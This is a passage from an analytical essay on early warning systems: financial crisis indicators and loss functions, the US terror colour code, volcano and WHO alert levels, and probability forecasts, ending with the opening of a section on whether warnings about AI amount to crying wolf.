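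The table shows the five indicators that Reinhart and colleagues singled out. The last column comes from *Are Currency Crises Predictable?* (Berg and Pattillo, 1999), which repeated the calculation for the same 20 countries and the same years.

| Indicator | Original ratio | Ratio when repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Real exchange rate, compared with its trend | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Exports | 0.42 | 0.49 |
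| Stock prices | 0.47 | 1.81 |
| Broad money divided by foreign reserves | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Output | 0.52 | 1.23 |

The real exchange rate adjusts for inflation, so it shows when a country's goods have become too expensive to sell abroad. Broad money divided by reserves compares the money that people might try to exchange for dollars with the dollars the central bank has. These two indicators and exports did about as well in the second test as in the first, but stock prices and output went from good indicators to worse than useless. Berg and Pattillo had used revised data and failed to match 14 of the original 76 crisis dates. They found that even small revisions could strongly affect the results.

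### A ratio that rewards silence

Reinhart and colleagues wanted thresholds that would balance the risk of many false signals against the risk of missing many crises, but the noise-to-signal ratio does not do this. To illustrate, two possible thresholds for the same indicator can be compared on a record of 1,000 quarters, 50 of which come shortly before a crisis.

| | Threshold X | Threshold Y |
|---|---|---|
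| Pre-crisis quarters with a signal | 10 of 50 (20%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Quiet quarters with a signal | 19 of 950 (2%) | 190 of 950 (20%) |
| Noise-to-signal ratio | 0.10 | 0.29 |

X has the better ratio, even though it misses 80% of the pre-crisis quarters, because the ratio measures how reliable a signal is but not how often signals occur. If the evidence forms two overlapping bell curves of the same width, the ratio keeps falling as the threshold rises, so an analyst who set the threshold to minimize it would get almost no signals.

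The analyst decides beforehand which thresholds to consider. Edison searched between the most extreme 10% and the most extreme 20% of months, and for most indicators in her replication the lowest ratio was at 10%, the strictest threshold allowed. A threshold this strict limits the hit rate. A country with four crises in 25 years has 96 pre-crisis months out of 300. At the 10% threshold only 30 months can give a signal, so the indicator catches at most 31% of the pre-crisis months, however good it is.

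An indicator may not need to signal in most of the months before a crisis, as long as it signals in at least one. By that standard, export growth signalled 72% of the crises in Edison's larger sample of 28 countries. But the indicators also rank very differently. The real exchange rate had the best noise-to-signal ratio but came only 15th by share of crises signalled, because it gave long runs of signals before some crises and none before many others.

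### What the policymaker minds

A loss function avoids this problem by asking the policymaker how much each error matters. Alessi and Detken (2011), in *Quasi real time early warning indicators for costly asset price boom/bust cycles*, used one to rank indicators for 18 rich countries:

loss = θ × miss rate + (1 − θ) × false alarm rate

Here θ (theta) lies between 0 and 1, and a higher θ means the policymaker gives more weight to missed crises. With equal weights, threshold X has a loss of 0.41 and threshold Y a loss of 0.25, so Y is better. A policymaker with no indicator could get a loss of 0.5 by always or never signalling. Alessi and Detken call the reduction from this loss the indicator's usefulness, which is 0.09 for X and 0.25 for Y.

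Peter Sarlin objected in 2013 that the formula ignores how rare crises are. With 50 pre-crisis quarters and 950 quiet ones, equal weights on the two rates make one missed quarter count as much as 19 false alarms. He multiplied each rate by how common its situation is:

loss = μ × 0.05 × miss rate + (1 − μ) × 0.95 × false alarm rate

With equal weights (μ = 0.5), one missed quarter counts as much as one false alarm. Never signalling then has the lowest loss, at 0.025, compared with 0.0295 for X and 0.1025 for Y. An early warning system is therefore useful only to someone who considers a miss much worse than a false alarm. The table shows how much worse, and gives the corresponding weights for each formula.

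| One missed quarter is as bad as | Best policy | Alessi and Detken's θ | Sarlin's μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1.9 false alarms | Never signal | Below 0.09 | Below 0.66 |
| 1.9 to 6.8 false alarms | X | 0.09 to 0.26 | 0.66 to 0.87 |
| 6.8 to 51 false alarms | Y | 0.26 to 0.73 | 0.87 to 0.98 |
| More than 51 false alarms | Always signal | Above 0.73 | Above 0.98 |

In a reply, *On policymakers' loss functions and the evaluation of early warning systems*, Alessi and Detken (2014) complained that Sarlin's approach is not robust to small changes in the preference weight and is hard to use for policy. The last column illustrates this sensitivity, since Y is best only at weights between 0.87 and 0.98. But the two formulas always agree once the weights are converted, so the dispute is about which number an official can sensibly specify. The number of false alarms in the first column is probably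 easier to discuss than either weight.

Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017), in *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction*, found that thresholds chosen to minimize loss on past data change erratically as new data arrive, and that they fit past crises at the expense of predicting future ones. One of their alternatives is to set the threshold beforehand from the policymaker's preferences alone, which is the cost-loss rule if the model produces well-calibrated probabilities.

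### Asia in 1997

Thailand gave up defending its currency in July 1997, and within months the crisis had spread to Indonesia, Malaysia and South Korea. Several early warning models already existed, so Berg and Pattillo could assess how useful those models would have been in late 1996.

A combined indicator for 23 countries added up the signals, giving more weight to indicators with a low noise-to-signal ratio. The probability of a crisis at each score was estimated from past experience, and a probability above 25% counted as an alarm.

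| | 1970 to April 1995 | May 1995 to December 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-crisis months with an alarm | 41% | 25% |
| Quiet months with an alarm | 15% | 15% |
| Alarms that were false | 63% | 63% |
| Months that came before a crisis | 18% | 27% |

The first column covers the crises used to set the thresholds, and the second covers new ones. The model did clearly worse on the new crises. These rates imply that d′ fell from about 0.8 to about 0.4. Yet the false alarm ratio stayed at 63%, because crises were more common in the second period and any alarm was therefore more likely to be right. Someone who looked only at how often the alarms were right would have missed the decline.

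An alarm still carried some information, since a crisis followed 37% of alarms and 24% of months without an alarm. But the evidence is weaker than a sample of 460 country-months would suggest, because it comes from 23 countries in a single episode. The model also misjudged the risk in some countries. In 1996 the estimated probability stayed below 17% in Thailand and Indonesia, and above 30% in Brazil and the Philippines, which had no crisis by the study's definition. Brazil devalued in January 1999, one month too late for even the last alarm of 1996 to count as correct.

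Two other models did no better than guessing. One, by Sachs, Tornell and Velasco, had explained 69% of the differences between 20 countries after the Mexican crisis, but the best version that Berg and Pattillo tried explained only 5% of the differences in 1997. Tornell later adjusted the model slightly so that it fitted both crises, but other researchers found that the adjusted version did poorly on 1998. Berg and Pattillo expect future papers to succeed in explaining past crises.

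The models were compared with guesswork, and a model can beat guesswork without beating well-informed people. Before the Asian crisis of 1997, well-informed people did badly too. Moody's, the credit rating agency, first signalled trouble in February 1997, when it gave Thailand a negative outlook, and it did not downgrade the other crisis countries until the middle of the year or later. Kaminsky (2000) compared 102 crises and argued that the Asian ones were not of a new kind, because they too had struck economies in distress. Edison's version of the model found signs of weakness in Asia months beforehand, but it frequently missed crises and predicted others that never came. She recommends using such models to decide which countries to examine more closely.

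### 2008 and the credit gap

The crisis of 2007–9 began in the banks of rich countries, which the currency models were not designed to cover. Afterwards Andrew Rose and Mark Spiegel tested more than 60 possible causes on 107 countries and found almost nothing that predicted which countries would suffer most. By contrast, Frankel and Saravelos (2010), in *Are Leading Indicators of Financial Crises Useful for Assessing Country Vulnerability?*, found that countries with larger foreign reserves in 2007 generally came through better. They took their indicators from the literature before 2008, so hindsight had less influence on the choice.

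Both studies were about which countries a global shock would hurt. Regulators also want to know when a shock is coming, and the most influential indicator for this has been the credit-to-GDP gap. It compares the debts of households and businesses, as a share of the country's annual output, with their long-term trend. If debts are 160% of GDP and the trend is 154%, the gap is six percentage points. In 2002 Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe, at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), proposed combining credit and asset prices, each measured against its trend. In 2009 Borio and Mathias Drehmann reported that a refined version would have signalled trouble in several of the banking systems then in difficulty.

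In 2010 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, made the gap the starting point for a new safeguard, the countercyclical capital buffer. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from shareholders and absorbs losses first. Under the committee's guide, regulators start to require extra capital when the gap passes two points, and the requirement rises steadily to 2.5% of the bank's risk-weighted assets when the gap reaches ten points. The six-point gap in the example would mean a buffer of 1.25%.

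BIS economists still minimized the noise-to-signal ratio, but only among thresholds that caught at least two-thirds of crises. In the earlier example, this requirement rules out X and leaves Y.

The main weakness of the credit-to-GDP gap is that it depends on a trend nobody can know until several more years of data have arrived. Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl found that later revisions to the American gap were as large as the gap itself. A long boom also pulls the trend upwards, so the gap can stay negative for years after a crash and hide the start of the next boom. The British gap was far below zero in the late 2010s, but the Bank of England raised the countercyclical capital buffer anyway. It cut the requirement to zero in March 2020, when the pandemic arrived with no prior sign in credit figures, and it now aims for 2% in ordinary times. A standing buffer, like Elazar's alert of the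 regular army in 1973, is inexpensive enough to maintain.

The credit gap also gave no signal before three American banks failed between March and May 2023, when American credit was below its trend. The banks, which had more than $500 billion of assets between them, failed after losses on bonds and runs by depositors. The failures did not grow into a general crisis, so they will not count as a miss on some lists of crises.

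### When credit and prices rise together

*Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) makes the strongest claim that crises are predictable. It covers 42 countries from 1950 to 2016, where the average chance of a banking crisis beginning was about 4% a year. Credit growth alone was a weak predictor, as growth one standard deviation higher raised the chance of a crisis within three years by only about five percentage points.

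They then defined a "red zone", or R-zone, in which three-year credit growth is in the top fifth of the sample and asset price growth is in the top third. A country is in the business R-zone if business debt has risen by more than nine percentage points of GDP and stock prices by more than about 30% after inflation. It is in the household R-zone if household debt has risen by more than 7.6 points and house prices by more than about 13%. The table shows how often a crisis began within three years when credit growth was in the top fifth.

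| Growth in asset prices | Business credit and stock prices | Household credit and house prices |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 19% | 28% |
| Middle third | 19% | 13% |
| Highest third (the R-zone) | 45% | 37% |

In normal times, when neither credit nor prices are growing fast, the risk of a crisis is about 7%. The pattern is clear for businesses but less so for households, where the risk is also high when house prices have done badly, perhaps because some of those booms had already begun to reverse.

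Within one year, the chance of a crisis in either R-zone is only 13–14%. Greenwood and colleagues see this as good news because it gives policymakers time to act. But a long delay also makes correct warnings look wrong. The United States was in the household R-zone every year from 2002 to 2006, and the crisis came in 2007. Under the three-year rule, the warnings of 2002 and 2003 count as false alarms and the next three as hits, though all five concerned the same boom. An official who had tightened lending rules in 2002 would have had to defend them through years of rising house prices.

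Crises also spread between countries. Germany was far from the R-zone in 2007, but about a third of the countries in the sample were in it. Once the model included this, it gave Germany a 37% chance of a crisis within three years, and the crisis came in 2008.

Greenwood and colleagues plot a policymaker's options as a mirror image of the ROC curve, replacing the false alarm rate with the share of quiet years that had no warning. At least one kind of R-zone came before 64% of crises. They conclude that policymakers should do nothing only if they think false alarms are extremely costly compared with misses, "perhaps implausibly so". In *Predictable financial crises*, a summary of the research on VoxEU, they call for "a little more policing, and a little less firefighting". The cost-loss rule gives a similar answer, since acting in the business R-zone is a mistake only if it costs more than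 45% of the loss it would prevent.

### Predicting crises that have not happened yet

The R-zone could fail on new crises, as the Asian models did. Greenwood and colleagues address part of this concern. Their results hold up when they set each year's thresholds using only earlier data, leave out the 2008 crisis, or use other lists of crises.

These checks can't remove hindsight from the choice of variables, since everyone knew by then that credit and house prices had mattered in 2008. But Borio and Lowe had published much the same combination five years before the crisis, which is the best answer to this objection. The exact probabilities are less certain. The 45% comes from 34 of about 75 country-years, which represent far fewer separate events because booms last several years and occur in many countries at once. The true figure could easily be 30% or 60%, but it is unlikely to be as low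 as 7%.

Machine learning has produced mixed results. It can find combinations of indicators that nobody thought to test, but it usually needs many examples, and the sample used by Greenwood and colleagues has only about 50 crises. Kristina Bluwstein and colleagues trained several models on data from 17 countries since 1870. The best reached an area under the ROC curve of about 0.87, compared with about 0.82 for a conventional regression. Their main test allowed a model to learn from later crises before predicting earlier ones, which a real forecaster cannot do. Johannes Beutel, Sophia List and Gregor von Schweinitz gave their models only data from before the period being predicted, and found that conventional regressions predicted better than machine learning.

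A newer approach is to predict market stress, which occurs to some degree all the time and so provides much more data than crises do. In 2025 Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues at the BIS used machine learning to forecast stress in the American markets for government bonds, foreign exchange and short-term loans up to a year ahead. Their models reduced the forecasting error by up to 27% compared with a simple extrapolation from past stress. However, most episodes of market stress pass without a banking crisis, so the result does not show that machine learning can predict banking crises.

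### The price of a false alarm

The cost of a false alarm depends on how the authority responds. In 2010 the Basel Committee estimated that requiring one percentage point more capital lowers a country's output by about 0.09%, because loans become slightly more expensive. A full buffer of 2.5% held for three years would cost about 0.7% of a year's output. The committee put the total loss from a banking crisis at 19% of a year's output if the economy recovers fully, and at 63% in the median of all the studies it reviewed, many of which found lasting damage. Nobody knows how much of this loss a buffer would prevent, so the table uses three assumed values and gives, for each, the chance of a crisis above which the buffer is worthwhile.

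| Share of the loss that the buffer prevents | Crisis costs 19% of output | Crisis costs 63% of output |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 71% | 21% |
| 10% | 36% | 11% |
| 25% | 14% | 4% |

If the buffer prevents at least a tenth of the loss, it is worth its cost in both R-zones, even at the lower estimate of a crisis's cost. In normal times, when the chance of a crisis is 7%, it pays for itself only in the bottom right-hand corner of the table. These figures support Greenwood and colleagues on bank capital, where a false alarm costs little.

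Raising interest rates to restrain borrowing does much more harm, because it slows the whole economy. Sweden's central bank raised its main rate from 0.25% to 2% in 2010 and 2011, partly because it worried about household debt. Inflation then fell well below its target, and by 2015 the bank had cut the rate below zero. Lars Svensson, a deputy governor who had opposed the policy, argued that it had kept unemployment needlessly high. No banking crisis followed, and the higher rates could have helped to prevent one, but Svensson calculated that the harm they did was far greater than any plausible benefit from preventing a crisis.

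### Warnings that change the outcome

Like a military alert, a financial warning can bring on the event it warns of. On 26 June 2008 Charles Schumer, an American senator, published a letter to regulators warning that IndyMac, a large mortgage lender in California, might fail. Over the next 11 working days its customers withdrew more than $1.3 billion, and on 11 July the authorities closed it. The bank's regulator blamed the letter. The Treasury's inspector general later attributed the failure to the bank's reckless lending, which suggests that the warning affected when the bank failed more than whether it failed.

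The risk that a credible warning will cause a crisis is greatest when a bank or currency would survive as long as most people expected it to. *Safety from Currency Crashes* (2000) notes that crises are especially hard to predict when the same economic conditions allow either a crisis or continued calm. Berg and Pattillo also worry that investors who all watch the same indicator may start a crisis when it crosses its threshold.

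Suppose a precaution costs 1% of the loss from a crisis and would prevent a fifth of that loss. If regulators can take it quietly, it is worthwhile once the chance of a crisis exceeds 5%. If it requires a public warning that has a 5% chance of starting a crisis when none was coming, the threshold rises to 24% under the formula for provocative alerts.

Financial warnings can also prevent the crises they predict. Berg and Pattillo point out that governments and lenders may respond to a signal in time to avoid a crisis, so a successful warning system could stop working once it is published. After 1997, many Asian governments built up very large foreign reserves, having seen what happened to countries with small ones. If that is partly why several of them weathered 2008 well, low reserves had been a useful warning, and a model estimated on the later years would have fewer crises to predict. Similarly,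 the 45% chance of a crisis in the business R-zone reflects whatever governments did about those booms, and it may have been higher had they done nothing.

One way to avoid starting a run is to warn in private. Since 2009 the International Monetary Fund and the Financial Stability Board, a body of regulators from the largest economies, have presented their early warnings to finance ministers and central bankers in closed meetings, usually twice a year. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from counting how many of those warnings came true.

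## Graded alert levels and probability forecasts

A closed briefing for finance ministers and a public alarm can concern the same danger and differ only in how much action they prompt. A graded warning system makes this difference explicit by having several levels, each with its own threshold, so people can take cheap precautions early and save expensive ones for stronger evidence.

### Two steps instead of one

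Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of 100. A first step, such as cancelling leave and checking equipment, costs 1 and would halve the loss, so it is worthwhile when the probability exceeds 1/50, or 2%. A full response, which includes the first step, costs 10 and would avert 95% of the loss. Moving from the first step to the full response costs another 9 and averts another 45, so it is worthwhile above 9/45, or 20%. An authority that has only the full response does nothing until the probability reaches 10/95, or about 10.5%.

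The table gives the expected cost of each choice.

| Probability of disaster | Do nothing | First step only | Full response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1.5 | 10.05 |
| 5% | 5 | 3.5 | 10.25 |
| 15% | 15 | 8.5 | 10.75 |
| 30% | 30 | 16 | 11.5 |

An authority with a single alarm does too little when the risk is 5% and too much when it is 15%. Suppose that over 100 months the risk is 1% in 80 of them, 5% in 12, 15% in six and 30% in two. With the single alarm, the authority orders eight full responses, of which 6.5 on average are unnecessary, and the total expected cost is about 228. With two alert levels, it orders two full responses, of which 1.4 on average are unnecessary, and the total expected cost falls to 196.

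The graded system also calls for the first step alone in 18 of the months, and no disaster follows in about 16.5 of them. If every raised level counts as an alarm, the graded system therefore has a higher false alarm ratio, at 90% compared with 81%. But its expensive false alarms are much rarer, and people are most likely to resent those.

A first step may also give officials more time to decide. If they have already found the buses and opened the shelters, they can safely wait another day before ordering an evacuation. But all these advantages depend on having a cheap step that reduces the loss, and on everyone knowing when to take it.

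### The American colour code

On 12 March 2002, six months after the attacks of 11 September, the United States introduced five coloured levels for the risk of terrorism: green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). The presidential directive required federal departments, except military facilities, to use the system and encouraged states and businesses to do the same. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, draws on questionnaires sent to 28 federal agencies and 56 states and territories about what they did.

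The directive left federal departments to draw up their own measures for each colour from general suggestions. At green, according to NOAA's *Security Advisory*, they were to consider rehearsing their plans, training staff and checking buildings for weaknesses. Shapiro and Cohen, two political scientists who wrote in 2007 about the system's failure, interviewed an official who had helped to design it. He said agencies and local governments were supposed to spend the first 12 months working out what they would do at each level, and the White House would then adjust the levels to produce the responses it wanted. The agencies had more urgent work and never wrote the plans.

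The directive also did not explain what evidence would justify each colour. An earlier federal plan, from January 2001, had described in detail the kinds of intelligence that would trigger each of its levels. The colour code instead defined risk as both the probability of an attack and its possible severity. The American Psychological Association objected that this conflated the two. A yellow alert could mean a likely small attack or an unlikely catastrophe, and these call for different precautions.

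When the government raised the level to orange in May 2003, its advisory listed possible targets including nuclear plants, dams, petrol stations, railways, bridges and banks. It also suggested that businesses consider installing caller ID. GAO found that most federal agencies already worked at a high level of security and made few changes, mostly adding patrols. Forty states described their response to the orange alert of December 2003. The main response was to strengthen existing measures in 16 states, introduce new ones in six and carry on as before in five, while the other 13 did a mixture. Three states said the government had asked them to guard sites including disused facilities and closed shopping malls.

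The cost of an orange alert is very uncertain. The US Conference of Mayors estimated that cities were spending an extra $69.5 million a week in March 2003, but only 145 of its 1,185 members had answered its survey, and they had no instructions on what to count. A director at a Washington think tank put the national cost at $1 billion a week by dividing the money Congress provided for a wartime security operation by the number of weeks it lasted. His figure therefore reflects budgets more than spending, and it includes precautions for the Iraq war. GAO did not think either estimate could support general conclusions.

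The threshold for an orange alert depends heavily on which estimate of its weekly cost is closer. If an attack would cost $100 billion and three weeks at orange would avert a tenth of that, an alert costing $1 billion a week is worthwhile only if the chance of an attack in those weeks exceeds 30%. At $69.5 million a week, which counts only the cities' costs, the threshold is about 2%. The government kept the country at orange for about 93 days between September 2002 and January 2004 without knowing which estimate was closer.

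When agencies and states complained of "code-orange alert fatigue", they meant that more than a few days at orange drained their security budgets and staff, which is different from a cry-wolf effect. Public confidence was a separate problem. In August 2004, during a presidential campaign, 38% of likely voters thought the government might be using the alerts for political reasons. People who suspect this have a reason to ignore an alert regardless of how many earlier ones were false.

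### A level that never came down

The government never used green or blue. Zuckerman (2012), in *National Terrorism Threat Level*, counted 17 changes of level, almost all between yellow and orange, and a single use of red. In practice, the five-level scale had been reduced to two. Yellow meant a "significant risk" of attack, but because it was the default level, it gave no information about the risk in any particular week.

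Fear of blame does much to push officials towards the middle of the scale. A commentator on the blog Security Debrief argued that the news media would "skewer" any official who lowered the level if an attack then followed. An official who keeps it at yellow suffers almost none of the consequences of doing so. Red would have shut down much of ordinary life, and an official who ordered it for nothing would have been blamed for the disruption.

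In September 2009, a task force reviewed the system. According to the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009), its members felt that the level "goes up" but had no way of coming down. They split evenly over whether to keep colours, but agreed that any new scale needed substantial reform. They recommended three levels with "guarded" as the normal state, alerts for particular regions or industries, and advice on what the public should do. Truthdig's *Terror Alerts Stuck on Yellow* adds that they wanted a raised level to fall within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it.

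An automatic end date is a good way to deal with blame, because an official who wants to continue an alert has to produce evidence for it. The same reasoning applied to the evacuation of Guadeloupe, where each further month needed its own justification. The system that replaced the colours in 2011 had only two kinds of alert, "elevated" and "imminent", and Sacramento County's *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)* explains that each alert had an expiry date that the government could extend.

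The new system then had the opposite fault. *The Problem of Warning* (Grossman, 2015) found that it had issued no alerts since it began, a period that included the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013. At the end of 2015 the government added a third, lower tier, the bulletin, for general trends that did not amount to a specific threat, and it has often renewed these bulletins. Officials evidently still wanted a way to say that the danger was above normal without saying where or when, as they had done with yellow.

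Shapiro and Cohen proposed that the federal government negotiate in advance with states and companies over the exact measures for each level, so that everyone would know what to do in an alert and have some reason to trust it. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2009) similarly argued in *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System* that an alert that leaves people vaguely frightened with nothing to do is ineffective and spreads the fear that terrorists want. The lack of an agreed action seems the most basic of the colour code's faults, because without one nobody can calculate a threshold for a level, and nobody loses anything obvious by leaving the level where it is.

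### How often volcano levels rise before an eruption

Terrorist attacks in the United States were too rare to show how well the colour-coded terrorism alerts worked, but volcanoes erupt often enough to test volcanic alerts. Most volcano observatories publish an alert level, commonly green, yellow, orange or red. Many of these scales date from around 1991, when scientists in the Philippines used a five-level scale before Pinatubo erupted.

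*An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises* (Winson, Costa and colleagues, 2014) compared alert levels with 194 eruptions of 60 volcanoes in 11 countries between 1990 and 2013. It covered the period from 30 days before each eruption until the eruption ended.

| What happened to the alert level | Eruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never raised | 75 | 39% |
| Raised only after the eruption began | 76 | 39% |
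| Raised, then lowered before the eruption | 5 | 3% |
| Raised beforehand, but not to a high level | 28 | 14% |
| Raised step by step to a high level in time | 10 | 5% |

Only 38 of the 194 eruptions, about a fifth, began with the alert level raised. Winson and colleagues also found that in 33% of all alerts issued, scientists raised the level and then lowered it without an eruption within 30 days.

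That 33% understates how often a raised level was a false alarm, because the total includes 76 alerts that scientists issued after the volcano had begun erupting. The published percentages imply that about 59 alerts were followed by no eruption or were withdrawn before one began. Another 43 were issued before an eruption and were still in force when it began, so roughly 60% of the 102 or so alerts that could have served as a forecast were false alarms. That ratio is still lower than the one for American tornado warnings, but the hit rate is much lower too.

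Winson and colleagues do not regard the 59 raised alerts as mistakes, because the volcanoes were restless and a raised level described them accurately. That is fair if a level only reports the state of the volcano. If it also triggers road closures or evacuations, the same 59 cases are false alarms that disrupted people's lives. They urge observatories to raise levels more freely, partly because scientists lowered alerts too soon in only five cases, which was rare compared with misses. But the 59 cases are a better guide than those five to the disruption a lower threshold would cause.

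A lower threshold also can't prevent every miss. Of the 194 eruptions, 154 were in the smallest classes, which include puffs of ash and steam explosions that may give no detectable sign beforehand. Scientists raised the level in time for about 30% of the larger eruptions. They did better at volcanoes with a sealed vent, where rising magma has to break rock, than at volcanoes that vent gas continuously (29% compared with 15%). The share was 14% at volcanoes with one or two seismometers nearby, and 43% at those with three or four as well as satellite positioning and gas measurements. These differences mostly reflect sensitivity, although observatories may have added instruments after missing an eruption, and the study uses only each volcano's most recent equipment list.

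Reluctance probably explains some of the rest. Among the 38 eruptions for which the alert level was raised in time, the middle of the scale was nearly three times as common as the top. A middle level is right if the chance of an eruption is moderate, but it is also comfortable for someone who fears being wrong either way. We cannot tell from the alert levels alone which reason applied.

### Who sets the threshold

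Papale, a volcanologist at Italy's national institute, argues in *Rational volcanic hazard forecasts and the use of volcanic alert levels* that scientists should not set alert levels at all. In his view, volcanoes do not change in steps, and the levels exist only because people attach actions to them. A scientist who changes the level is therefore in effect deciding whether to close a road or evacuate a town. In most countries, scientists have neither the expertise nor the mandate for such decisions.

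Papale worries that the consequences then distort the science. Carina Fearnley's study of five American observatories found that scientists weighed social as well as environmental risks when they moved between levels, although official policy told them to rely on the science. Terms in the scales such as "elevated" or "slight" make this easy, because scientists can decide what counts. Winson and colleagues report that in 2013 scientists kept Indonesia's Sinabung volcano below the highest level even while ash rose 7–10 km, because few people on the ground were in danger. The scientists waited until a lava dome was likely to collapse, so that an evacuation would fit the risk. That may have been a sensible decision about evacuation, but it would have misled anyone who took the level as a description of the volcano's activity.

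Papale argues that scientists should publish probabilities, with their uncertainty, and leave officials to set the thresholds. Officials could still use graded levels. He argues that a city cannot go straight from no action to evacuation, and should first close tourist areas, reduce fuel stocks and shut down blast furnaces, taking each step at its own probability threshold. He makes exceptions for ash warnings to aircraft, where speed matters most, and for places where precautions are so cheap that a rough scale is enough.

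If observatories had recorded probabilities before the 194 eruptions, researchers could also now distinguish cases in which scientists saw no danger from cases in which they saw it but hesitated to issue a warning. The first problem requires better instruments, and the second requires a lower warning threshold.

Probability forecasts may be poor, and officials may not use them well. In Guadeloupe, the prefect had Tomblin's estimate of 12.5% but still treated a disaster as almost certain. Dividing the work as Papale suggests would make such errors visible, but someone would still have to teach officials how to use a probability such as 12.5%. Papale says this takes years of cooperation before a crisis.

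### Giving the public the number

Ordinary people also have different thresholds for acting, so a single alarm cannot suit them all. If the chance of a damaging storm is 5%, someone whose cost-loss ratio is 2% should act and someone whose ratio is 10% should wait. A probability forecast lets each of them decide, if they can use it.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, asked volunteers to keep a town's roads free of ice over a series of simulated nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them untreated on a freezing night incurred a $6,000 penalty, so the best policy was to salt whenever the chance of freezing exceeded about 17%. Every volunteer saw a forecast temperature and a recommendation on whether to salt. The researchers varied how often the recommendation to salt was a false alarm, and gave some volunteers the probability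 of freezing as well.

Very high and very low levels of false alarms both led to worse decisions. Advice with almost no false alarms has to miss many nights that do freeze. Between the extremes, slightly lowering the level of false alarms did not significantly change how often people followed the advice or how good their decisions were. Adding the probability improved both, which agrees with Bolton and Katok's finding that students heeded probabilities more than recommendations alone.

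The result suggests that a modest fall in false alarms, for which the Weather Service decided to accept more missed tornadoes, does little to increase compliance. But the volunteers used play money, faced a familiar hazard and learned the outcome after every night, while a family hears a few tornado warnings a year and hardly ever learns what its own risk was.

People who receive a warning without a probability tend to make up their own. Lindell, Huang and colleagues (2016) showed 155 people 15 hypothetical tornado warnings, each drawn as an outline on a map, and asked how likely a tornado was to strike their own position. Participants judged the risk highest in the middle, lower just inside the edge and lower again just outside, although the Weather Service does not say that the risk varies within the outline. They also expected to take shelter more often where they thought the risk was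 higher. They were grading the warning themselves, and their grading may be wrong, because a tornado can easily be near the edge.

A probability forecast needs to state clearly what event the number refers to. Gigerenzer and colleagues (2005) asked people in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means. New York was the only city where most people chose the standard meaning, that it rains on three in ten such days. Many people in the European cities thought it would rain for 30% of the time or over 30% of the area. Tornadoes pose a harder problem, because the chance that one will strike a given house is tiny even in a serious outbreak. The American Storm Prediction Center's daily outlooks give the chance of a tornado within 25 miles of a point, and call 2% "marginal", 5% "slight" and 10% "enhanced". Readers who see only the word "slight" or only the number 5% may dismiss a risk that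 is many times the normal one. It is probably better to give both the word and the number, along with advice on what to do.

### One alarm for the whole world

The World Health Organization (WHO) has to alert nearly 200 governments at once, and for years it had only one level of formal alert. Under health regulations that came into force in 2007, its director-general, advised by a committee of experts, decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern".

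WHO first declared a public health emergency of international concern on 25 April 2009, for a new strain of influenza known as swine flu. It had a separate six-phase scale for pandemic influenza, and on 11 June it moved to phase six, which meant a pandemic. The phases measured how far the virus had spread, not how many people it killed. Some governments had contracts with vaccine makers that took effect at phase six. France ordered 94 million doses but vaccinated fewer than one person in ten.

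The disease turned out to be mild for most people. By early 2010 Wolfgang Wodarg, a German politician who chaired the health committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, was calling it a false pandemic that drug companies had promoted. In 2011 an independent review for WHO found no evidence of commercial influence, but it criticized the phases as needlessly complicated and regretted the lack of a measure of severity.

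The phase six warning was correct about spread but close to a false alarm about severity. The virus did spread around the world, as WHO had said. Dawood and colleagues (2012) estimated that it killed about 284,000 people in the first year, far more than the 18,500 deaths that laboratories had confirmed but in the range of an ordinary influenza season. Having six levels did not help, because they graded spread rather than severity and automatically triggered an expensive action. In 2013 WHO replaced them with four and advised countries to base their measures on their own risk assessments.

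WHO was next criticized for acting too late. Ebola was spreading in West Africa by March 2014, but WHO did not declare an emergency until 8 August, when nearly 1,000 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000. The attacks over swine flu may have made WHO more cautious, as people often say. But internal emails that the Associated Press published in 2015 show that officials also feared a declaration would anger the affected countries and damage their economies. Those fears would have raised the threshold for declaring an emergency even if nobody had criticized WHO over swine flu in 2009.

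A WHO emergency declaration can harm the country concerned because others may respond by closing borders and stopping flights, often against WHO's advice. This makes the threshold for a declaration high, and with only one alert level, there is no formal step below it. The panel that reviewed the Ebola response in 2015 therefore asked WHO to consider an intermediate level that would bring in help sooner. A second review proposed one the following year, called an international public health alert. In January 2020 the emergency committee on the new coronavirus was divided over whether to recommend a declaration, and it too asked for an intermediate level. WHO declared the emergency a week later.

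When governments amended the regulations in June 2024, they added a tier above the existing international emergency. A "pandemic emergency" is an international emergency that is spreading widely, or at high risk of doing so, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and cause serious social and economic disruption. Negotiators had also discussed an "early action alert" below the existing emergency but left it out. The amendments took effect in September 2025, except in countries that had rejected them, such as the United States.

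The new tier considers severity, which the 2009 phases did not. But it does nothing for an outbreak at the stage Ebola had reached in spring 2014, when a modest amount of money and a few hundred health workers might have been the equivalent of the first step in the example. The main argument against a lower tier is that WHO could use it as other officials use yellow, to avoid deciding on the level above. This would be less likely if each alert at the lower tier released a fixed sum for the response and lapsed after a few weeks unless the committee renewed it.

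## Warnings about AI that have not come true

Warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) are harder to check than warnings about epidemics, because many concern systems that nobody has built yet and give neither a date nor a probability. After an epidemic, health officials can count the cases and judge whether WHO's alarm was justified. Some people nevertheless accuse those who warn about AI of crying wolf. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, told a panel in December 2024 that people were starting to discount such predictions because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world".

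Whether it is fair to accuse someone of crying wolf about AI depends on what they said. A prediction with a date can be shown wrong once the date passes. Judging a stated probability takes many cases or a long time. Nobody can test a claim about later systems until those systems exist. And someone who takes a precaution may not expect the harm to happen.

### GPT-2 and the statements of 2023

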